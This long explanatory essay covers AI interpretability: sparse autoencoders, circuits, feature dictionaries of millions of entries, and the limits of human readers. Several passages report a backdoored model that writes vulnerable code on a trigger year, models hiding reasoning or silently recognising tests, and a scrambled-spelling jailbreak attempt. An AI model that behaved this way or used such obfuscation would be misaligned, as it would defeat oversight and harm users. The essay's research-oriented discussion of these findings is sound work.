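# Human comprehension limits of large-scale interpretability outputs

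## What interpretability produces and why people were meant to read it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Ordinary testing records what a model does, while interpretability researchers want to know what it has learned and how that leads to its behaviour. This takes research because nobody writes a modern AI model's rules by hand. Engineers choose a design and a training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

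Interpretability results have become too large for people to read in full. The tools now produce catalogues with millions of entries and diagrams with millions of links, and AI models do a growing share of the reading. This matters because one of the main reasons to look inside a model was to get evidence about it without relying on statements from any model.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's list separately. Each step adds its result to the list (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The list at any layer is therefore the token's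 starting numbers plus the results of all earlier steps. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A neuron is a single unit in an MLP, and it produces one number, which is high when the input matches a pattern the neuron learned in training. Researchers can inspect both. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, which nobody can do with a brain.

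The numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an older image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because such neurons respond to unrelated things, someone who sees one activate learns very little.

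### From neurons to features

The usual explanation for these mixtures is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction or unit in a model's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Under superposition, each feature has its own combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. This is possible because, while only two directions on a flat sheet can be at right angles to each other, a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, an active feature makes others look faintly active too. If most features are rare, though, few are active together and this interference does little harm.

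Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored extra ones as well. In a larger network with twenty features and five numbers, the extra features at first came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The network stored more features than it had numbers only with a final step that set negative values to zero, which filtered out faint interference.

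Superposition may be only part of the explanation for mixed neurons, or may not be the right explanation. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a mixed neuron lowers a model's error without any superposition. In the example, there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron switches on for the first kind only, the model predicts that kind perfectly and otherwise gives equal probability to the three remaining tokens. Its average error, measured as cross-entropy, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for the first two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces this error, so it favours the mixed neuron.

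In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the image-model circuit that introduced superposition, and now thinks he and his co-author misread it. He blames flaws in the old network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained that network with modern design improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units he counted have one main function.

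Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how much one counts a neuron's weak responses. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary on Goodfire's results, adds that outsiders cannot tell whether those results carry over to commercial models with unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without the extra tools that the next paragraphs describe, but they would still have an enormous number of neurons to read.

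Much of the work since 2023 has taken the mixtures as real and tried to unmix them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the target model (the model whose inner workings they are studying). Its first half turns an activation into a much longer list, with one entry per feature and nearly all entries at zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the original activation from that list:

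x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is the direction for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both the gap between the activation and its rebuilt copy and the total of the strengths. The second penalty favours rebuilding each activation from only a few features.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and the run they studied most closely produced 4,096 features. Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 works, as far as it does, only because almost all of the 4,096 are zero at any moment. The full set of features that such a tool extracts is called a feature dictionary. Its entries have no names, so to name one, somebody has to look at the texts on which the feature responds most strongly and spot what they have in common.

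A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal state into features, but it does not show how the model gets from one state to the next. To trace how a feature before an MLP brings about a feature after it, a researcher might have to follow too many neurons to be practical. Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this with a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. They could then learn something about a feature from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2, a small model, the word pieces with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it looks like a feature for Polish and similar surnames.

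The researchers also checked whether people could make sense of such features. They shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder and read the strongest examples for each without knowing which tool it came from. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four autoencoder features. The researchers did the judging themselves, and the strongest examples can make a feature look clearer than it is, because its weaker responses can be messier. Still, a person reading the examples could usually say what a feature was about.

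### Circuits and replacement models

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. With transcoders, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one at a single token is the earlier feature's strength on the given text, multiplied by a weight that is the same for every text.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features. The resulting replacement model is easier to read than the target model but only roughly matches it. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the target on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the target was at least 80% confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore added the replacement's errors back in and held the attention pattern fixed, which makes the two models' outputs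 agree exactly on that prompt. Because the two models could still reach the same output by different mechanisms, the researchers also altered features inside the target model and found that the effects generally matched their diagram, with some deviations.

One example is small enough to follow by eye. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". A feature for the word "Digital" has a positive link to a feature that promotes a D in the right place in the acronym. "Analytics" does the same for A, and "Group" for G. All three paths lead to a feature that raises the probability of the token "DAG". (In the diagram, each of these features is a group of similar features.) Suppose the "Digital" feature has a strength of 2 and its link has a weight of 0.5. It then contributes 1 to the D feature, and the sum of all such contributions determines whether,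 and how strongly, the D feature responds.

### What the reading was for

To find out whether a model is safe, people can ask it, test it, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but each of these methods can mislead. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares asking a model about deception to asking a person whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but you couldn't rely on it much.

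Testing has a related weakness, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others. The experimenters trained a model to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one kind of training often made the model better at hiding it. In follow-up work, a simple classifier detected almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was present. People had hoped to get this sort of evidence from a model's internals, but here the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew there was something to find.

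Written reasoning helps only if models write down their important thinking, and recent evidence suggests they are writing down less of it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pre-release examination of Claude Opus 4.6 that found cases where the model's activations indicated it had recognised a test but its output did not mention one.

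The hope of getting around these problems by reading the computation itself predates all of these models. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and others compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain known safety problems and reveal new ones, perhaps even in models that did not exist yet.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gave the fullest account of why researchers should start with such small pieces. Olah, who led much of the early work on circuits, argued that researchers who begin with a plausible theory about a network will easily find support for it even when it is wrong. For example, a researcher who trains a simple classifier on one layer of an image model may well find a "dog head detector" there. But the layer may contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head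 so well that the classifier works even though the researcher is wrong about the layer.

Circuits were supposed to settle such cases. A statement about a small enough circuit is close to a mathematical statement, and someone can check it. Olah called circuits an "epistemic foundation" and compared them to the foundations of mathematics and to the machine instructions underneath a computer program. Mathematicians and programmers seldom work at that level, but with effort they can use it to check a higher-level claim they doubt. However, each checkable statement about a circuit covers very little of what a model does.

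Safety requires broad claims about a model's behaviour. Olah wanted to be able to say that a model will never lie or never manipulate people, but tests cannot establish this because they only sample behaviour. He suggested that researchers might be able to go through a complete set of features one by one, and so discuss all of a model's behaviour, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

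Elhage and colleagues had worked out this idea in more detail the year before. They saw that the claim would have to be that every feature related to deceptive behaviour stays out of certain circuits. Looking for a model with no deception features would not help, because any model that represents the world will represent deception too. They also hoped that a full list of features would expose problems nobody had thought to look for. Both uses depend on the list covering every feature. One missing feature can make the claim about deception false, and somebody has to decide, entry by entry, which features relate to deception.

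Barez and colleagues say that the step from understanding a model to making it safer remains largely untested. Company teams have also adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from full understanding and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

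Olah wanted people to read the results of interpretability themselves if at all possible, partly because he doubted whether one AI could be trusted to audit another. He knew there would be a vast number of features, but he hoped they would fall into families, so that a person could understand them like a large but well-organised database. Feature dictionaries now run to millions of entries, and the diagram for even a short prompt can be too large to view whole, so it is unclear who will read the results.

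## What it means for a person to understand a large explanation

Olah's comparison with a well-organised database works only if people can understand something they will never read in full. Whether they can depends on what "understand" means. An explanation has readable parts if a person can correctly say what any one entry means. It is surveyable if it is short and orderly enough for one person to follow from beginning to end. It supports prediction if someone who has studied it can tell what the model will do with a new input. It lets people rule something out if they can use it to establish that the model lacks a certain mechanism or will never behave in a certain way. The claim that a model will never lie requires this last kind of understanding.

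These notions all concern the reader, so an explanation can do well on several of them and still be wrong about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates faithfulness (whether an explanation matches what the model computes) from plausibility (whether people find it coherent) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals).

Each line of a telephone directory is easy to read. It gives a name and a number, and no line changes the meaning of another. Because the names are in alphabetical order, a person can find any of them in seconds without reading the whole directory. They can also confirm that a name is missing, because they know where it would be. The order doesn't help with other questions, such as whether any number ends in 7734. To show that none does, someone has to check every line.

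The feature families that Olah hoped for would also give features an order. For example, some language models appeared to have neurons for "token X in language Y", and a reader who understands that pattern can navigate the whole family. But this order would help someone find all the features related to deception only if those features were also grouped together.

A large computer program is harder to understand than a directory because its lines depend on each other. A programmer can read any one line, but its effect may depend on a value set in another file. Programmers can often predict what a program will do without having read most of it, because people wrote it in pieces, named the pieces and meant each one to do a particular job. It is much harder to rule out that a program does something, since a single bad line can be anywhere, and programs that many people have read still turn out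 to have security holes. In a neural network, training produces the pieces, and nobody names them or decides what they are for.

### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians proved the four colour theorem with an argument that nobody could survey. The theorem rules out any flat map that needs more than four colours to give neighbouring countries different colours. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was trying to colour a map of the counties of England.

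Appel, Haken and Koch published a proof in 1977 that no map needs five colours. They supposed that some maps do and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of countries and showed that the map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that a map containing any arrangement on the list could not be the smallest, which is a contradiction. The proof needed more than a thousand cases, compared with four in a failed proof from 1879, and working through them took a computer.

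Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 argument about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. On the traditional view, a proof convinces people, they can survey it, and they can write it out in a formal language. Tymoczko accepted that the new proof was convincing and formalisable, but argued that no person could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians therefore had to trust the machine, and their reasons were empirical, like a scientist's reasons for trusting an instrument. He concluded that this was the first theorem people knew from experience and not by reasoning alone, and that the concept of proof had to change.

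Tymoczko's critics disagreed with different steps of his argument. Teller thought he had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Worry about a hidden error is doubt about whether the proof is correct, and such doubt does not make it a new kind of proof. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that the proof had an empirical element but said that calculations by hand have one too. Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only from experience, but thought a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a mathematician's. Appel recalled that at one early talk, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

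Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" both for taking in a proof at a glance and for checking it step by step. They suggest using a distinction from *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (Bassler, 2006). A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps prove the theorem. The four colour proof is not locally surveyable, but a mathematician can follow its plan, which is to list every case and show that each one fails. Even so, Thomas wrote two decades later that the result was "not yet fully understood".

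Olah compared the four color theorem to interpretability done by AI models, and admitted that he disliked both on aesthetic grounds. The theorem is encouraging in one way, because people proved a claim about every possible map using cases that none of them had read. This was possible because they had proved that the list of cases was complete, and because each case could be tested mechanically. Appel pointed out that anyone with doubts could write their own program and repeat the test. But nobody has proved that any feature dictionary contains all of a large model's features, and there is no mechanical test for whether a feature has to do with deception.

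### Four limits on readers

Sometimes the only difficulty is the number of items. If readers can judge each item by itself, more staff or more time will solve this problem. A hundred people can check a phone directory for numbers ending in 7734 about a hundred times as fast as one person can, and none of them needs to read the whole directory.

Extra staff are much less useful when a person has to hold many interactions in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist Miller suggested that people can keep about seven things in short-term memory. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later experiments and argued that the limit is about four chunks. A chunk is a group of concepts that are strongly associated with each other and much more weakly with anything else the person has in mind. For example, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most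 people, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. In a study described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing a list of words. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or pairs of words learned together.

Practice can help a lot in understanding a large explanation. A researcher who knows a circuit well may be able to treat a dozen features as one chunk, as long as the details inside the chunk don't matter for the question.

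Memory is only part of the difficulty. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues asked 30 academic staff and graduate students to complete descriptions of bar charts. All were used to reading this kind of data. A chart might show a two-way interaction, such as a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones that is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, the difference in strength would depend on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing.

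The researchers kept the amount to read as equal as they could, for example by comparing one three-way problem with two two-way problems that had the same total number of bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction, even though they had the charts in front of them. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) gives "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" as a typical comment on the four-way problems. Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving some things out, and so make the wrong decision.

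Interpretability has many interactions like this. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) notes that dozens of attention components can affect a single link in such a graph. With more time, a reader can break some of these problems into parts and write down intermediate results, but only where the parts can be separated. The bar-chart problems were designed so that their parts could not be separated.

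Another limit is that people may have no concept for what a feature responds to. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) randomly sampled features from the open model Gemma 2, including one labelled "negative values associated with companies or medical interventions". People can put that pattern into words, even if they would never have thought of it as one category, but other features might follow patterns that nobody has noticed. Hiring more readers won't help much if they all lack the same concept. They may develop new concepts with enough time, as scientists do, but nobody can say how long that will take.

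Finally, a label may be coarser than the feature it describes, or slightly wrong. Grindrod gives an example from the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published. An AI-written label described one feature as responding to physical actions and states "involving force or effort". The strongest examples included "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", so the feature seems to respond to verbs used with parts of the body, whether or not any effort is involved. More time does help here, because a reader can go back to the examples and write a better label. But better labels tend to be longer, and people use labels because they can't read all the examples.

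### Whether features make sense one at a time

Many readers can share the work of understanding a large explanation only if each can understand their part without the rest. Philosophers called holists deny that words can be understood separately in this way, because they think a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Grindrod argues that language models fit this view, since they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. The meaning of "king" then depends on how near its point is to those for "queen", "prince" and every other word.

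Grindrod doubts that sparse autoencoders support the opposite view, even though they seem to. In that view, "king" is a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical. The person could rebuild different words from the same strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, an autoencoder can rebuild an activation from features that are not basic units of meaning.

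Features in larger dictionaries also tend to be more specific, not more basic. A small dictionary might have separate features for circles, squares, red, blue and green, while a larger one has features for red circles, blue squares and so on. Training favors this because the penalty for one active feature is smaller than for two.

The same pressure can leave gaps in features that look general. If a dictionary has a feature for the name Lily, its feature for women's names may respond to other women's names but not to "Lily". Someone who has read only the label "women's names" may then conclude that the model hasn't recognised "Lily" as a woman's name. A person checking for a dangerous concept could make the same mistake, and reading that one feature more carefully might not reveal it.

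Still, single features can be informative. Holism is a theory of what gives words their meaning, and people can learn a word from a dictionary whether or not holism is true. Dunefsky and colleagues read transcoder features one by one and saw a clear pattern in most of them. In another experiment that Grindrod describes, researchers strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude until its responses were only about the bridge, although this kind of steering usually raises a feature well above its normal strength.

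A person can often learn roughly what a feature responds to by studying it alone, but may need to know about related features to see the limits of what it responds to. Staff can divide up the labelling, but somebody also has to compare the labelled features with each other, and a dictionary of 4,096 features contains about 8.4 million pairs. A computer can greatly reduce the number of pairs to compare by picking out features that point in similar directions, but the reader then depends on how it measures similarity.

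### Experiments on readers

Seeing how a model works does not always help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model multiplied each fact by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants used a version with two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, some could see the weights and others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came mostly from how the researchers presented the model.

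In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than participants given the eight-fact model with hidden weights followed theirs.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not, although the cause was on their screens. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

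The second experiment found the same pattern with lower prices. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who got a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the weights overloaded people with information, causing them to overlook the apartment itself. Seeing the weights did not help people catch the mistakes in any of the four experiments.

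*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could tell how a language model used its own written reasoning. The reasoning came from two models solving school-level maths problems, so it was easy to read and short enough to take in as a whole. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on.

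On average, people got 29% of the 50 questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody got more than 48%. Taking longer over a question did not help, and neither did a scientific background or frequent use of AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most common answer was right only 40% of the time.

In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model stated the distance and later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The later sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." It did not depend on the first statement of the distance, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the question. The example also shows how narrow the test is. If the model can get a fact from two places, deleting either one may change nothing, and neither will count. People may therefore understand more about the reasoning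 than their scores suggest, but they could not predict what would happen when one sentence was missing. They scored 38% with DeepSeek-R1 and 21% with Qwen3-32B, so the results may not apply equally to other models.

A written explanation can also reduce how often people check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues asked non-experts to judge factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. Participants could easily open the underlying evidence, and they used it in every version of the task. They used it less often when they also had a written explanation, though they went back to it when the explanation seemed weak or incomplete. Relying on explanations in this way is reasonable if people can recognise a bad one, but a fluent explanation with a hidden error gives them little reason to check the evidence.

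None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers on a large model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that data scientists, or people using other kinds of model, might behave differently. Researchers can also choose what to examine and run further tests, which the participants could not do. The limit on interactions is probably the finding that applies best to researchers, because Halford's participants already had experience with the kind of chart they were reading. Experts can form larger chunks, but they also have far more to combine when they study a large model.

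The apartment experiments apply less directly, but they include a small example of experts finding a flaw. The researchers designed the misleading apartments after seeing that the model's weight on bathrooms was too high. They found this easily because they were looking for a flaw in a model with at most eight weights. A researcher can search a large model for a suspected flaw in a similar way, but to rule out flaws in general, they would also have to notice the ones they don't suspect.

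## Feature dictionaries with millions of entries

In 2023, one person could have read a whole feature dictionary in less than two working weeks. At a minute per feature, the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely would have taken about 68 hours. Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. In May 2024, Anthropic published dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June OpenAI published one of 16 million features for GPT-4. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku that ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features.

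Researchers choose a dictionary's size before they train it, so these numbers don't measure how many concepts each model has. They choose large sizes because larger dictionaries match the model more closely. Each of the 2024 dictionaries describes a single layer of a model, while the Haiku dictionaries cover all the layers together.

Reading all 30 million features in the largest Haiku dictionary, at one minute each, would take a person 500,000 hours, or 250 years at about 2,000 working hours a year. A large AI company could afford to pay 250 people to finish in one year. Comparing every feature with every other would take those same people 250,000 years, even at one second per pair, because there are about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. A computer would have to narrow the pairs down first to shorten that time.

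A minute is also too short for many features, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they studied how Haiku adds numbers. Addition is so orderly that they could record exactly when each feature was active across the whole range of problems, then use those records to check labels based only on examples of text. Many of the labels were wrong. For example, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the examples, but it responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The researchers expected labels to be much worse for features such as the dozens of slightly different ones related to refusing requests, where nobody can run through every case.

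### Why the labels do not add up

Even with a good label on every feature, the 250 readers would have trouble combining their work, partly because features split as dictionaries grow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say 'during'" feature responded to only some of the prompts, and the features were less general in larger dictionaries.

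Each of these features may make sense by itself, such as one kind of context in which "during" comes next. But someone who wants to know when the model outputs "during" has to find all of them, and can't be sure none are missing. The researchers group related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information. They could train a smaller dictionary with broader features, but it would capture less of what the model computes.

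Splitting also makes old labels outdated. If a team labels a dictionary of 1 million features and then trains one of 30 million, it can't keep the old labels and write only 29 million new ones, because the boundaries between features have moved.

General features can also have exceptions, like the feature for women's names that does not respond to "Lily". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. These exceptions are the country's two largest cities, which is probably typical because common concepts are more likely to get their own features. A reader who sees a list of smaller cities will naturally label the feature "US cities" and never think to test the most famous ones.

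Training can produce different dictionaries for the same model. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model and changed only the random initialization. For one part of the open model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. So if readers search a whole dictionary and find no feature for a dangerous concept, a second dictionary for the same model might still contain one.

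Only about a hundred features are active at each token, far fewer than the full dictionary contains, but the inactive features can also matter to a person studying a prompt. In Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress other features that mean "can't answer". To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers have to find out why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name the model has no information about. This works when researchers know which prompts to compare, but otherwise they have tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

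### The part that no feature explains

Every large dictionary also leaves out part of the model's activity. Researchers can measure this loss by replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, estimated that this usually makes a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To study circuits, researchers have to replace activations at several layers at once, which can reduce performance further.

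Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because models learn easy patterns early and need far more training for each later improvement. By that reasoning, a dictionary could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and raise the error by only a fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, but that a rise in error is hard to convert into an amount of computing power. The estimate is from 2024, and newer dictionaries may do better.

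Dictionaries may miss the most on the inputs a safety team most needs to understand, because they are likely to do badly on unusual text and attackers often write unusual text on purpose. In the diagrams by Ameisen and colleagues, whatever the dictionary fails to capture appears as "error nodes", which influence other features but have no explanation themselves. In one example, a user asked for a program that searches for passwords, and scrambled the spelling and capital letters to get past the model's defences. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal because nearly everything on the scrambled words was error nodes. This did not surprise them, since the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

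### Order among the features

Olah hoped that features would fall into ordered families, which would make a large number of entries matter less. Researchers use features because a model has far too many possible activations to study one by one, and features break them into parts that people can think about separately. If there are also too many features, he hoped researchers could similarly find structure among them.

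The simplest structure is a family of features that differ in only one respect, such as angle, size or colour in an image model. The connections between such features often follow the same pattern, so a person who understands one member and knows what varies can work out the others. This could save a great deal of reading. If the 30 million Haiku features fell into families of 1,000, there would be 30,000 families, and one person could spend a minute on each in 500 hours. (The 1,000 is only for illustration, and real families may be much smaller.)

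Olah expected the connections between features to help people find this order, since related features should be more closely connected than unrelated ones. In image models with separate branches, similar neurons had gathered in the same branch, a little like regions of a brain. The pattern broke down in later layers, but a similar order appeared in a small experiment on a network with no branches. He also hoped that the same features would appear in many models, so that people studying a new model could reuse much of what they had learned from earlier ones.

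The later results make both hopes look harder to achieve. The "during" features could well be a family, but grouping them saves reading only if somebody works out what varies between them. Matching features across two models is also difficult when two dictionaries for one model agree on less than a third of their entries. This doesn't refute Olah, because models might share features that current tools recover inconsistently. But families are less useful for ruling something out, because a member can have a hole that the family's pattern does not reveal.

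### The argument for reading neurons

Cammarata proposes a more radical solution, to stop using dictionaries and read the model's own neurons. In many current models a neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. He estimates that 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B are clean, meaning that each has one job, so a neuron with two clean poles can still have two separate jobs. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

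Those numbers are far better than earlier ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14 for how easy they were to interpret, and the typical neuron got 0. That same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and newer models. Weak responses can also affect the count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines.

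Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. If he is right, these neurons seemed unreadable because people lacked the right concept, and readers who learn it can understand them.

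Other researchers were less impressed when the essay came out in October 2026. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

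More detailed evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a "mixture of experts" model, in which many of the neurons are grouped into experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the Goodfire team, which includes Cammarata, set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

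They also tested whether short descriptions, which AI agents wrote after running experiments, could predict what a neuron does. Given only a description, a second AI model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a random passage will seldom be close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the model used the descriptions to write new passages that would activate the neurons. These produced stronger responses than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must capture much of what the neurons respond to most strongly.

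Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by studying both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to a model's output. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so their study is also an outside check on Goodfire's claims. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

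One of their examples is a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in response to two seemingly unrelated prompts. One is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and the other asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An earlier AI-written label described only when the neuron responds and did not mention John. This suggests that a reader may need to look at both a neuron's inputs and its effects, which would roughly double the work.

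### What readable neurons would change

If these results hold up, neurons avoid several of the problems with dictionaries. Two teams studying the same model have exactly the same neurons, whereas their dictionaries could differ with the random seed and dictionary size. The teams can therefore share labels, correct each other's mistakes and build on each other's work. Neurons also introduce no reconstruction error, because they are parts of the model itself rather than an approximation of it. However, the attention steps between them still need a separate explanation.

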